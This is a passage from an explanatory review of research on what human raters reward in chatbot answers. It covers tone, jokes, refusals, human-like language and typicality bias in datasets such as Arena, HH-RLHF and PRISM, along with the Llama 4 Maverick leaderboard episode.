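Caoui doubts that the length coefficient measures only a preference for wordiness. A complete answer to a complicated question needs more words than a superficial one, but the demand model adjusts only for each language model's average quality and has no direct measure of whether a particular answer was complete or correct. If a language model's longest answers also have the most substance, the length coefficient will include some of the effect of their better content.

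### Matching, rewriting and searching for features

One way to deal with this problem is to compare equally correct answers. For example, researchers can take mathematics questions that both models solved correctly and test whether the friendlier explanation wins more often. Differences in correctness then can't explain the result, although one explanation may still be clearer or more complete.

Matching answers in this way shows whether raters like a friendly tone, but not whether they choose it over accuracy. To measure that, researchers need to compare pairs in which the friendly answer is wrong and the plain one is right with pairs in which the plain answer is wrong and the friendly one is right. If raters choose the wrong answer 40% of the time when it is friendly and 25% of the time when it is plain, moving the friendly tone from the right answer to the wrong one lowers the right answer's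 share of the vote by 15 percentage points, from 75% to 60%.

Checking facts at this scale used to be impractical, but AI systems can now do much of it. In July 2026 Arena introduced an optional ranking based partly on factual accuracy. Software extracts individual claims from a sample of answers, and AI agents search the web to estimate how likely each claim is to be true. Arena contrasts this with style control, which adjusts for presentation without checking whether it hid errors. Researchers could use the same accuracy labels to find pairs of equally accurate answers, but they would need to be careful, because an answer that makes no claims contains no errors and may still be useless. In about a quarter of the text comparisons, neither answer made a claim that could be checked online.

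Counterfactual pairs test cause and effect more directly. Each pair consists of two versions of one answer that differ, as far as possible, in a single feature. A researcher might have a writer or a language model make the plain explanation of autumn leaves more enthusiastic, then randomly assign raters to see one version or the other beside the same rival answer. Since the facts, the question and the rival answer stay the same, any difference in votes must come from the rewriting. LMSYS hoped to run similar randomised trials for length and Markdown.

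If raters see side by side the two versions, which differ only in tone, a slight preference could decide nearly every vote. The result would show which tone people like, but would exaggerate how much tone matters between answers that also differ in content.

All these methods require somebody to decide in advance which features to test. Movva and colleagues instead found features with a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that learns to describe complicated data with a small number of active features at a time. They trained it on the differences between paired answers, had a language model describe each feature in words, and tested which features predicted the raters' choices. This kind of search can find influences that nobody thought to look for. But some of the many candidates will match the votes by chance, so researchers should confirm them on comparisons that they did not use in the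 search. They should also check the descriptions, because a feature labelled "humour" might actually respond to short, casual sentences.

### What can go wrong

Formatting can be part of what makes an answer good. Numbered steps, for example, make a recipe easier to follow. Style control estimates how much voters like lists on average and removes that amount from a model's score, whether or not its lists help the reader. A model's rank after style control is therefore not simply its "true" rank. Arena now says that "rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do", since good communication is part of a chatbot's job.

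Scale AI ran into this problem with two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, which did not consistently format their answers through OpenAI's API. Controlling for Markdown alone raised o3 from ninth place to fifth. The corrected rank is a better estimate of o3's knowledge, but the uncorrected rank may be more useful to somebody who has to read its unformatted answers every day.

The opposite error occurs when researchers leave out a quality that correlates with the feature. LMSYS gives the example of a model that writes out its steps on a reasoning problem, which makes its answer both longer and more likely to be right. If the regression doesn't include correctness, it will attribute some of the votes for right answers to length, and adjusting for length will then lower the scores of models that reason carefully.

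Rewriting avoids this problem only if the rewrite changes nothing else. Suppose the plain answer about leaves says that many trees make their red pigment in autumn, and the enthusiastic version says that trees whip up a fresh batch of red every autumn. The enthusiastic version has also dropped the word "many", which makes it less accurate. Enthusiastic rewrites may also be longer or sound more confident. If a language model does the rewriting, raters may be responding to that model's general style, which the original answer lacks. Researchers can reduce this last problem by also having the model rewrite the plain answer in a neutral tone.

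Tone is also difficult to measure because researchers often use language models to label it, and these labels can be unreliable. Caoui used such labels, and LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reports that rankings changed again after the site added them and emoji counts to style control. When Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to pick the better of two summaries, its choice sometimes changed with the order of the material. Labelling the tone of a single answer is a different task, but a model may make errors there too, for instance by mistaking exclamation marks for warmth.

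A label's definition can also mix things that raters treat differently. In Caoui's study, a negative answer could be unfavourable, critical or emotionally intense, and one example was "this is a terrible idea". That category would include both an outraged rant and sound advice not to mix bleach with ammonia, so it could not show whether voters disliked the emotion or the bad news. Random labelling mistakes usually make an effect look smaller than it is. Mistakes that depend on an answer's quality are worse, because they can make an effect appear where none exists. If a labelling model tends to call well-written answers "warm", a preference for good writing will look like a preference for warmth.

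### Criteria for judging the evidence

These problems suggest some questions to ask of any study that claims to find an effect of emotion or novelty:

- **Did the researchers allow for length and formatting?** If not, the effect may shrink as it did in the example of the cheerful answers. A large raw difference is only a reason to look further.
- **Did they know which answers were correct?** Without that information, a study may show that raters like a quality but not that they choose it over accuracy.
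- **Did they change the feature themselves, or only observe it?** Random assignment of rewritten answers is much better evidence of a cause than a correlation in existing votes, provided that somebody checked what else the rewrite changed.
- **Who labelled the feature?** Labels from a language model are more convincing if people have checked a sample and mostly agreed with them.
- **How many votes does the effect change?** With enough data, a shift from 50% to 51% can be statistically significant. It can still matter in a close ranking, but it doesn't mean that raters generally choose charm over substance.
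- **Which raters and which tasks does it cover?** An average can hide opposite tastes, as it does for tables, and volunteers on Arena may not vote like paid annotators.

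## Do people vote for enthusiasm, jokes and provocation?

Visitors to Arena choose very enthusiastic answers over neutral ones about 64% of the time. Flippant jokes tend to win votes on Arena and Reddit, but they lose votes among the paid workers who judged Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. Across several datasets, people slightly favour answers that sound less like a person talking. For most of this evidence, the researchers did not check whether the answers were correct, and some of the questions may not have had a correct answer.

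### Arena's study of tone

In 2025 Arena extended style control, its adjustment for length and formatting, to cover emotion, and called the new version Sentiment Control. Recent models seemed more emotionally expressive than older ones, and Arena wanted to know whether this helped them in the ranking.

Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, read each conversation and gave the chatbot's replies one of five labels. "Very positive" meant excited, highly encouraging or very cheerful, "positive" meant friendly and supportive, and "neutral" meant calm and factual. "Negative" meant mildly critical, frustrated or dismissive, and "very negative" meant angry, sarcastic or strongly dismissive. Arena instructed Gemini to ignore the user's messages and whether the subject was happy or sad, so a calm answer about winning the lottery should count as neutral.

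Arena also counted the emojis in each answer, then fitted the same kind of regression with tone and emojis added to the existing style control features. Positive tone had a strong positive effect on votes. After the adjustment, xAI's Grok 3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Anthropic's more subdued Claude 3.7 rose.

To see whether tone mattered apart from formatting, Arena ran an ablation, removing the formatting features from its statistical model and keeping only tone and emojis. Positive tone still helped an answer, and neutral and negative tones still hurt it. This adds little to the main result, because the estimated effect of tone can then include the effects of length and formatting.

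Arena then worked out how often each tone beat each of the others. It reported these results among others:

| Comparison | Share won by the first tone | Lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive against negative | 78% | 220 |
| Very negative against negative | 65% | 108 |
| Very positive against neutral | 64% | 100 |
| Very negative against neutral | 54% | 28 |

The last column converts the shares into Elo points, the scale on which Arena usually gives its scores. Elo comes from chess, and a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. If P is the share of votes and d is the lead, then

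P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), so d = 400 × log₁₀(P / (1 − P))

A share of 64% means odds of 0.64 to 0.36, or 1.78 to 1. The base-10 logarithm of 1.78 is 0.25, and 400 times 0.25 is 100.

These 100 points probably overstate the effect of enthusiasm. The shares seem to be simple tallies of votes, without the regression's adjustments, so enthusiastic answers may win partly because they are longer or come from newer models. If the newer, more expressive models are also better, enthusiastic answers would win more often even if voters ignored tone.

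Arena acknowledges that the study was observational and that positive answers may simply have been better. The study did not measure accuracy, so the 64% figure can't show whether voters chose cheerful answers over correct ones.

### When harsh answers win

Neutral answers lost to every tone except the mildly negative. Even very negative answers narrowly beat them, so voters did not simply prefer pleasant answers to unpleasant ones. Arena suggests that people generally prefer emotional expression to dry, factual replies. If so, arousal matters as well as valence.

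Arena also gives a simpler explanation for the success of very negative answers. Some users type "Roast me" or "Make fun of me" and vote for the chatbot that does so. These users asked for harshness, so it isn't a confound in those conversations.

The 54% could therefore be an average of two very different win rates. If half of the comparisons between very negative and neutral answers came from requests for a roast, and the very negative answer won 80% of those, it would have won only 28% of the rest. Arena did not give a separate figure for conversations in which nobody had asked for insults, so its study can't show whether people enjoy unprompted sarcasm.

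The labels add some uncertainty. Arena published examples of each tone but did not report checking Gemini's labels against human judgment. Gemini also had to choose one tone for a whole conversation, even if the chatbot began warmly and ended with a stern warning. Like Caoui's, the "negative" label combines replies that voters may treat differently, here dismissive and critical ones.

### The Llama 4 Maverick case

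In April 2025 Meta put a model on Arena that it had customised for conversation. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), which announced the Llama 4 models on 5 April, reported that "an experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick scored 1417 on the site. That score put it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

The Maverick that Meta released for download was a different model from the one on Arena. Interconnects' *Llama 4* reported that many people found it behaved drastically differently, even when they followed Meta's recommended instructions. Users noticed that the public version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers that had done so well with voters.

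On 8 April Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's comparisons. In a statement reproduced by the programmer Willison (2025), it said that Meta had not followed Arena's policy in the way it expects of companies that submit models, and that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena promised to update its rules and add the model's public version to the site.

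Meta told the news site The Verge that it experiments with many versions of its models and that this one was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that Arena had not specifically forbidden customised models and that the name Meta used on the site included the word "Experimental". But Meta did not say that the model people could download was different from the one that earned the score.

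*Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that the public version had entered the ranking in 32nd place by 12 April. It describes the experimental version's answers as longer, more heavily formatted and full of emoticons.

Charm may explain only part of the fall from second place to 32nd on Arena. Meta didn't explain in its announcement how the two versions differed, and tone may have been only one of many changes. Style control lowered the experimental version only from second place to fifth, so answer length and formatting probably account for only a small part of the gap. Rankings can also exaggerate differences, because many models on the site have nearly the same score, as The Decoder notes.

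Willingness to answer may also win votes. Meta said that the Llama 4 models refused fewer than 2% of requests on debated political and social topics, compared with 7% for Llama 3.3. A much broader study of preference data found that Arena's voters dislike refusals more than almost anything else about an answer.

### Searching the data for features

Arena chose its five tones in advance. In their study of preference data, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, Movva and colleagues instead had a computer look for whatever distinguished the answers in each pair. They applied the method to seven datasets, including Arena, Reddit, HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment.

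They first converted each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents the meaning of a text. They then subtracted one answer's numbers from the other's to represent how the two differ. With the two answers about autumn leaves, the trees and pigments that both mention would mostly cancel out, while the delighted tone and the hotel guest would remain. Next, they trained a sparse autoencoder to rebuild these differences from 32 features, using about four for any one pair. A positive value for a feature means that answer A has more of it, and a negative value means that answer B does.

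The features come without names, so Movva and colleagues showed the language model GPT-5 five pairs with large values for each feature and asked what set the answers apart. A smaller model then applied GPT-5's description to 300 other pairs. The researchers dropped the feature if these judgments didn't match its values better than chance, which left about 20 of the 32 features in each dataset. The descriptions are only approximate, since the average correlation between the judgments and the values was 0.33, where 1 would be a perfect match.

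Finally, they tested whether each feature predicted the raters' choices between answers of equal length:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α + βz + γℓ)))

Here z is the value of the feature, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α accounts for any general tendency to choose answer A. The coefficient β measures how strongly the feature predicts the choice, and γ does the same for length. Movva and colleagues converted β into a change in win rate, which is easier to interpret. The regression includes only length and one feature at a time, so β can still reflect the effect of another feature that often occurs with the one being tested.

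The 32 features predict people's choices much better in some datasets than in others. On Arena, they achieved 93% of a trained reward model's improvement over chance. On HH-RLHF, they achieved only 30%, so they miss much of what influenced the workers who compared answers for that dataset.

Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems, before their analysis. They reasoned that correctness might decide those votes and that embeddings were unlikely to capture it. Their results therefore apply to requests such as those for advice, opinions or stories, and can't show whether people would vote for a wrong answer because it was funny.

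### Jokes, warmth and optimism

The table below lists some effects related to emotion and provocation. Each number is the change in win rate, in percentage points, associated with that feature.

| Dataset | What the answer does | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Arena | Answers cautiously, without committing itself | −21 |
| Arena | Avoids sexual or intimate descriptions | −14 |
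| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |
| Reddit | Gives a joke or one-liner instead of detailed guidance | +3 |
| HH-RLHF | Keeps a neutral tone without profanity | +14 |
| HH-RLHF | Gives substantive advice, not brief enthusiastic affirmation | +6 |
| HH-RLHF | Avoids expressing emotions or moral judgments | −5 |
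| PRISM | Keeps a neutral, formal tone and avoids inflammatory language | +9 |
| PRISM | Offers general emotional support instead of practical advice | +7 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Takes an optimistic view and leaves out criticism | +12 |
| Community Alignment | Focuses on emotions, empathy and mental well-being | −5 |

The smallest of these effects may be noise. Movva and colleagues could describe 25 features in the Reddit data, but only 12 of them reliably predicted votes, and the 3-point gain for jokes is among the weaker effects.

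Features found separately in each dataset are hard to compare, so the researchers also had a language model look for the same 12 features in 10,000 pairs from each dataset. A flippant joke in place of substantive advice made an answer more likely to be preferred on Reddit and Arena, but less likely in HH-RLHF. An informal, expressive tone, with jokes, exclamations or emojis, was a strong advantage on Arena but a disadvantage in PRISM, where no other feature had a larger effect.

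The joke in this comparison replaces the advice. A worker who rejected it may have wanted an answer rather than disliked humour, and the result doesn't show how a full answer with a joke in it would have done. Something similar happened in Community Alignment, where answers that stressed environmental sustainability did 34 points worse. Three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so they are unlikely to have been hostile to sustainability. They were probably rejecting irrelevant answers. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs, they found cases such as a user who wanted ideas for elegant formal outfits and got a recommendation to rent or buy second-hand.

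Neither PRISM's participants nor HH-RLHF's workers seem to have had a general preference for warm or cold answers. PRISM's participants favoured a neutral, formal tone but also favoured emotional support over practical advice. HH-RLHF's workers liked answers without profanity but slightly disliked answers that avoided all emotion and moral judgment.

An average near zero could also come from one group liking emotional answers and another disliking them. Community Alignment has enough ratings per person to check this. Its annotators differed very little in how they responded to a focus on emotions and empathy, and far more in whether they preferred paragraphs or lists.

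Community Alignment's annotators favoured hopeful answers that left out criticism, while Reddit's voters favoured a critical stance that emphasised harms and negative consequences. This feature covers both provocation and honest warnings about a bad plan, so Reddit's voters may have been rewarding either. In PKU-SafeRLHF, another of the seven datasets, emotionally charged language about the user's behaviour was associated with a gain of only 2 points, which is little evidence that outrage wins votes.

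### Refusals, sexual content and the relabelled votes

The largest effect on Arena was voters' dislike of refusals. In the pairs where this feature was strongest, one chatbot refused to write something toxic and the other usually wrote it. Voters overwhelmingly chose the one that didn't refuse. Many of the examples Movva and colleagues print are requests for sexual or grotesque fiction.

Voters also favoured sexual descriptions independently of their dislike of refusals. The effect remained when the researchers controlled for refusals in the regression, and when they left out every pair containing an explicit refusal. However, a separate feature for explicit or erotic content where the other answer refused was associated with a gain of only 1 point, so the size of this preference is uncertain.

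People on Arena write their own prompts, and somebody who asks for an erotic story presumably wants one. These votes show that users reward a chatbot for doing what they asked, including when the request is provocative, but not that a shocking answer to an ordinary question would gain votes.

Voters' dislike of refusals may also explain part of Arena's result on tone. Chatbots usually decline requests in a calm or slightly dismissive way, which Gemini would have labelled neutral or negative. Sentiment Control had no separate term for refusals, so it could not distinguish their effect from the effect of tone.

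Movva and colleagues then tested how these votes affect a reward model. They swapped the labels on the 1,000 Arena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, so that the refusal counted as the winner. They trained one reward model on the original votes and another on the altered ones, and tested both on the safety questions in the RewardBench 2 benchmark, where guessing would score 25%. The model trained on the original votes scored 8.9%, which means it had learned to favour unsafe answers. The one trained on the altered votes scored 46.2%. The two models' scores on other abilities, including mathematics and following instructions, did not differ by more than the margin of error.

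Since the researchers changed only the labels, this is good evidence that the votes caused the reward model's preference for unsafe answers. It goes further than the correlations in the table, which don't show why people voted as they did. Still, 46.2% is less than half, so the altered model often preferred an answer other than the safe one.

The same swap changed the ranking of chatbots, moving 16 of the 30 models by at least 50 Elo points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points, enough to raise its win rate against a previously equal rival from 50% to 66%, and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. Llama 4 Maverick dropped five places, which suggests that it was popular partly because it answered requests other models refused.

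Swapping the labels overrules the voters, and the votes themselves can't justify that. Few people would object to a swap in the case of instructions for a crime, but one of the printed examples is a darkly comic interview with a plane-crash survivor who hints that she ate the other passengers. One chatbot refused to write it because it implied harmful acts, and a voter who thought the refusal was the worse answer wasn't obviously mistaken.

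### Do people want chatbots to sound human?

A study of human-like language seems to contradict Arena's result. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, introduced a measure called HumT, which uses the small language model GPT-2 to estimate whether a text sounds like something a person would say. They put "He said", "She said" or "It said" in front of the text and calculate

HumT = log[(P(He said + text) + P(She said + text)) / P(It said + text)]

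where P is the probability that GPT-2 gives to the resulting string, averaged over repeated calculations. "Hello!" gets a positive score, because people say it far more often than things do. Computer code gets a negative one. The measure uses only the first 300 characters of an answer, so it depends heavily on the opening. When four people judged samples of text for themselves, they largely agreed on which ones sounded human, and their judgments matched the scores better than chance.

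Cheng and colleagues then compared the preferred and rejected answers in five datasets, including Reddit, HH-RLHF, PRISM and an early collection of Arena votes. In every dataset, the preferred answers sounded less human on average. They also sounded less warm and more socially distant. The largest difference was in PRISM, where the average HumT score was 0.04 for preferred answers and 0.08 for rejected ones. Because HumT is a logarithm, this means the preferred answers were about 4% less human-like on this scale.

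That difference is small. It isn't a share of votes, so it doesn't mean, for example, that the less human-like answer won 54% of the time.

People may also have preferred the less human-sounding answers for reasons other than tone. Cheng and colleagues compared answers to the same prompts, but did not adjust for length, quality or the strength of the models. In one of their examples from the early Arena votes, a user asked how to make some code run asynchronously. The rejected answer began by cheerfully promising to help, while the preferred one listed several ways to do it. In another, a user asked a chatbot's age, and the rejected answer claimed to be 30 years old. People had good reasons to reject both answers even if they didn't mind a human tone.

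For a fairer test, Cheng and colleagues trained a version of Meta's Llama 3 to sound less human and compared it with the original. Three people judged each pair of answers to 500 prompts, chosen because the two models' tones clearly differed on them. The less human-like answer won on 40% of the prompts and the original on 36%, a difference that could be due to chance. Some people called the original "friendly" and "engaging", while others found it "too friendly". One participant disliked an AI "implying that it's sorry since they do not feel things". Several preferred the less human-like version because it was less wordy, so the two versions still differed in more than tone.

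People can dislike human-like openings and still like enthusiasm. In the answers that Cheng and colleagues studied, HumT correlated at only 0.45 with warmth, so many answers were high on one and low on the other. A chatbot could present a list of hiking routes with great excitement and never say "I". It could also open with "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", which sounds like a person and is the kind of answer Arena's voters reject.

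### Why the results disagree

The people who judged these answers wanted different things. A Reddit voter is usually reading somebody else's question and can enjoy a joke without needing the advice. The person who asked might feel differently. Some Arena visitors use it for fun. HH-RLHF's workers were doing a paid job in which a joke didn't help the imagined user.

Age and gender seem to matter less than the setting. Within PRISM, Cheng and colleagues found no statistically significant differences by race, gender, age or familiarity with language models in how people responded to human-like language.

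The prompts differed too. Many of PRISM's conversations were about subjects such as abortion and religion, where a joke can easily seem disrespectful. PRISM also limited replies to 50 words, so a joke or a friendly greeting left less room for an answer. When participants only greeted the chatbot, the pattern reversed and they gave higher ratings to slightly more human-like replies, but the difference was not statistically significant. Caoui's analysis of Arena votes also suggests that the prompt affects what voters prefer, since most of the apparent advantage of a positive tone disappeared once the analysis allowed voters' tastes to vary with the prompt.

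The instructions given to raters directly shaped some results. In HH-RLHF, answers that went along with violent or illegal requests did 14 points worse, whereas Arena's voters voted against refusals. In the HH-RLHF conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour, Anthropic had asked its workers to pick the more harmful answer, and the published data count the other one as preferred, so those preferences reflect judgments of harm rather than enjoyment. Arena gives its voters no such task. PRISM's participants had no guidelines either, and they still disliked informality, so instructions can't be the whole explanation.

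The range of answers in each dataset also limited what researchers could learn from it. PRISM's 21 models varied widely in style and in how readily they refused. Community Alignment's answers all came from one model, so they varied in content but had a fairly consistent style. Movva and colleagues could therefore learn a lot from Community Alignment about optimism and sustainability, but much less about jokes.

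The datasets differ in audience, prompts, instructions and models all at once, so these comparisons can't show how much each contributed. An experiment could separate the effects of audience and instructions by showing the same pairs of answers to volunteers and paid workers, and giving Anthropic's instructions to half of each group and no instructions to the other half.

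## Do raters favour the new or the familiar?

Raters tend to prefer wording that a language model finds easy to predict. The preference is modest and may exist partly because predictable text is often better. Professional writers tend to prefer less predictable wording when they judge fiction, and ordinary readers seem to enjoy a fresh plot more than fresh vocabulary.

### The evidence for typicality bias

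Chatbots often give much the same answer each time to requests that have many good answers. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who asks five times for a joke about coffee and is told each time that the coffee filed a police report because it got mugged. Researchers call this mode collapse, after the statistical term for the most common value, and had mostly blamed the training method. Zhang and colleagues suspected the raters. Research on mere exposure and processing fluency suggests that people like familiar, easily read text, and they called this tendency typicality bias.

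They wrote the reward for an answer y as a sum:

r(y) = u(y) + α log p(y) + ε

Here u(y) is the answer's true usefulness, p(y) is the probability that a base language model gives it, and ε is an error term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. The weight α measures typicality bias. If α is zero, typicality makes no difference. If it is positive, raters choose the more typical of two equally useful answers more than half the time.

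Nobody can observe true usefulness, so the researchers used HelpSteer, whose annotators scored correctness and overall helpfulness separately. They tested whether the more typical answer had the higher helpfulness score in 6,874 pairs of answers with the same prompt and correctness score. They estimated α, the weight on typicality, using probabilities from two base models, and got 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. Both estimates are far too large to be due to chance. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other would win about 59% of the time. When the researchers used all 28,283 available pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, the estimates fell to 0.46 and 0.49.

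Most preference datasets have no separate score for correctness. For four of them, Zhang and colleagues used a simpler test, counting how often a base model assigned a higher probability to the preferred answer than to the other one. They sampled 2,500 pairs from each dataset and repeated the count with five base models. If typicality and preference were unrelated, the result would be 50%.

| Dataset | Who judged | Preferred answer was more typical |
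|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summary comparisons | People | 51.6–56.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | People | 56.2–60.8% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 57.5–60.2% |
| Skywork Preference | A mixture | 58.8–61.7% |

Only the first two datasets consist purely of human judgments, and in the first the effect is small. The simpler test also doesn't control for correctness. A summary that invents a fact may be both less probable and worse, so raters who reject it don't necessarily prefer the familiar.

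### From a slight preference to one joke

Training can turn a small typicality bias into a large one. In the ideal solution to RLHF, an answer's new probability is proportional to its old one times exp(reward/β), with β the strength of the penalty. Putting the new reward equation into that solution gives

p′(y) ∝ p(y) × exp((u(y) + α log p(y)) / β) = p(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(u(y) / β)

The second step works because exp((α/β) log p) equals p raised to the power α/β. The error term has the same value for every answer, so it drops out. Zhang and colleagues write γ for the exponent 1 + α/β. For two equally useful answers, training raises the ratio of their probabilities to the power γ.

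Suppose the starting model tells the mugging joke twice as often as an equally funny one about a latte in therapy. With invented values of α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, γ is 3, and the 2:1 ratio becomes 2³:1, or 8:1. If the model knew only these two jokes, a user who asked twice would have an 80% chance of hearing the same joke both times, up from 56%.

The measured weights can't be used directly in this formula, because it uses the log probability of the whole answer, whereas the HelpSteer test used the average per token. For jokes of 20 tokens, a weight of 0.57 on the average is equivalent to 0.0285 on the total. At β = 0.1, γ would then be about 1.29, and a 2:1 ratio would become 2.4:1. This still favours the better-known joke, but not nearly enough to make the model tell it every time.

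Something other than raters' preferences must also narrow the answers. Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of poems from Tülu 3, an open family of models with a saved copy from each stage of training. The base model scored 45.4%. The score fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and to 10.8% after training on preferences. The larger fall therefore came before any training on preferences. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't always reduce diversity, however. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that, depending on the model and the dataset, a model's outputs can be more varied than the texts it is meant to match.

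*Verbalized Sampling* (ICML 2026) is named after a prompting method that makes answers more varied without retraining the model. Instead of asking for one joke, the user asks for five, with the probability of each. This helps because the most typical response to such a request is a varied list rather than a single well-worn joke. In creative writing, the method raised automatic diversity scores to between 1.6 and 2.1 times those of ordinary prompts.

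People noticed the difference too. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), they gave pairs of jokes an average of 1.83 with ordinary prompts and 3.01 with verbalized sampling. Asking for a plain list of five jokes, without probabilities, scored almost as high, at 2.93. A plain list helped less with poems, which averaged 1.90 with ordinary prompts, 2.07 with a list and 2.39 with verbalized sampling. The raters were not asked which outputs they liked better.

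### Is likely text simply better?

Zhang and colleagues matched the pairs only on correctness, not on HelpSteer's coherence score, so the paired answers could still differ in quality. HelpSteer's annotators could miss errors, and a correct answer can be clumsy or beside the point. If clumsy answers are both less probable and less helpful, α would be positive even among raters who don't care whether wording is familiar.

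Length may also contribute, because the regression did not control for it. The opening words of a text are hard to predict, and in a short text they make up more of the average. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) found that a one-word story, "Silence", scored as extremely unpredictable, and they fixed this by giving the model the prompt first. Zhang and colleagues also calculated the probability of each answer given its prompt, which should help, but longer answers, which raters often like, may still look more typical on average.

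Errors in the correctness scores could also make the bias look too small. Research on processing fluency suggests that text seems truer when it is easy to read, so some typical answers may have received higher correctness scores than they deserved. Matching on those scores would then pair some typical answers with unusual ones that were more accurate. If raters still found the typical answers more helpful, their bias would be stronger than α indicates.

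A cleaner test would compare texts of equal quality that differ only in how predictable they are. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to create such pairs with stories by Zephyr, a small open model, and found it surprisingly difficult. Telling the model to write something improbable did not make its stories less predictable. Raising the temperature setting, which makes a model choose unlikely words more often, made them less predictable but damaged some of them. In one, a map shows a river that, according to the next line, hasn't existed for centuries. They also picked out the least predictable stories Zephyr wrote at its normal temperature, and two of the four they read had serious breaks in logic.

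The two researchers scored eight pairs without knowing which story was which, and preferred the more predictable one in six. The sample is tiny, and they had chosen four of the pairs for their large differences. Still, a rater who rejects a story because its river vanishes is reacting to a real fault, and a measure like α would count that choice as a preference for typical text. The HelpSteer result therefore shows that raters reward predictable text, but not how often they favour it over something better.

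### Professional writers and general readers

Unusual wording does better in fiction, at least with experts. Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, asked 26 professional writers to read passages closely, about half from New Yorker fiction and half by language models. An expression counted as creative only if the writers judged that it made sense alone, fitted its context and seemed original. The researchers then compared the 8,618 judgments with how rare each sequence of words was in collections of several trillion tokens.

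Rare wording made an expression more likely to seem creative, but rarity was a poor guide by itself. An increase of one standard deviation in rarity roughly doubled the odds that raters would call an expression creative, yet in about 91% of judgments on the rarest quarter of expressions, they did not. GPT-5 described blessings said "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", which is rare but made no sense in context. About a quarter of the expressions judged creative were less rare than average, including "Even when you're here, you're not here", which uses only everyday words to describe an emotionally distant partner.

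Saakyan and colleagues also looked at which texts people preferred. They had GPT-5 count the original expressions in the texts from 450 comparisons by expert writers and 450 by Arena's voters. Both groups tended to prefer the texts with more original expressions. Each one-unit difference in the length-adjusted count multiplied the odds of winning by 1.88 among the experts and by 1.24 among Arena's voters, though the Arena result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

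Each expert comparison paired a human author's text with a language model's. The professional writers in the main study found more creative expressions in human writing, so originality may partly be a proxy for other things that experts like about human prose. The Arena comparisons avoid this problem because language models wrote both texts, and the effect was smaller there.

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), readers with Master of Fine Arts training strongly preferred the writing of human authors to that of AI models working from a prompt, while college-educated general readers preferred the AI's. Once the models had been fine-tuned on books, both groups favoured the AI, with estimated win rates for writing quality of 58% among the trained readers and 70% among the others. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) suggests that fine-tuning may have removed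 the clichés and ornate phrases that experts had used to recognise AI text. If so, the experts had preferred human writing partly because they disliked clichés, which general readers hardly minded.

General readers may even enjoy conventional writing. Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026), in *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, took ten winning stories from a flash fiction competition and had GPT-4o write a new story from the premise of each. They asked 101 people, who did not know where the stories came from, to compare the versions. In 67% of the judgments, people enjoyed GPT-4o's story more.

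The participants also said which story was kitschier, using whichever of four definitions they agreed with most. For the 17 who defined kitsch as easy to read and instantly accessible, the estimated chance of enjoying GPT-4o's story more was 80% when they judged it kitschier and 52% when they judged the human story kitschier. These readers apparently liked a story more for being easy. The pattern was reversed for people who defined kitsch as bad art, but their definition already implied that they disliked the story they called kitschier.

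### Fresh ideas in familiar words

People can prefer familiar wording and still like new ideas. *Evaluation Framework for AI Creativity* (Sathya, Huang and Cheng, 2026) reports a study in which 115 people each read one of 12 stories by Google's Gemini 3 Pro. They rated how much they enjoyed the story and how creative it was, answered questions about 11 features, and then rated its creativity again. Fresh vocabulary carried 17.6% of the weight in predicting the final creativity rating, but only 4.5% in predicting enjoyment. For enjoyment, a fresh plot carried 13.9% and empathy with the characters 20.8%.

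These figures are rough, since no more than 11 people read each story. They also rest on correlations between a reader's own answers, which may be inflated if people who enjoyed a story rated its plot generously. But they are consistent with Saakyan and colleagues' finding that expressions made of everyday words can be creative. They also suggest a limit to the HelpSteer test. The probability that a base model gives a text depends heavily on its wording, so the same raters could favour typical phrasing and still welcome a new idea in plain words, such as the idea that red pigment works as a sunscreen for leaves.

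The timing of the question seems to matter too. Sathya and colleagues collected creativity ratings twice. The first ratings depended mainly on emotional response and little on novelty, but novelty was the most important factor in the second. Just before the second rating, the readers had answered three questions about novelty, which may have made them pay more attention to it. Most preference data are closer to the first ratings, because raters choose quickly and nobody asks them about originality beforehand.

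Whether raters favour novelty should also depend on the task. Many factual questions have a standard explanation, and an answer that departs from it may well be wrong. A standard joke, by contrast, is less funny to anyone who has heard it. *HumorGen* (2026), a study of jokes about news headlines, lists surprise as a feature of 57% of winning jokes and cliché as a feature of 65% of losing ones. It doesn't give the share of losing jokes that were surprising, so we can't tell from these figures whether surprise helped. The three human evaluators agreed on only 31.7% of the pairs, which suggests that people have little shared taste in jokes for a reward model to learn.

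### Do model judges prefer predictable text?

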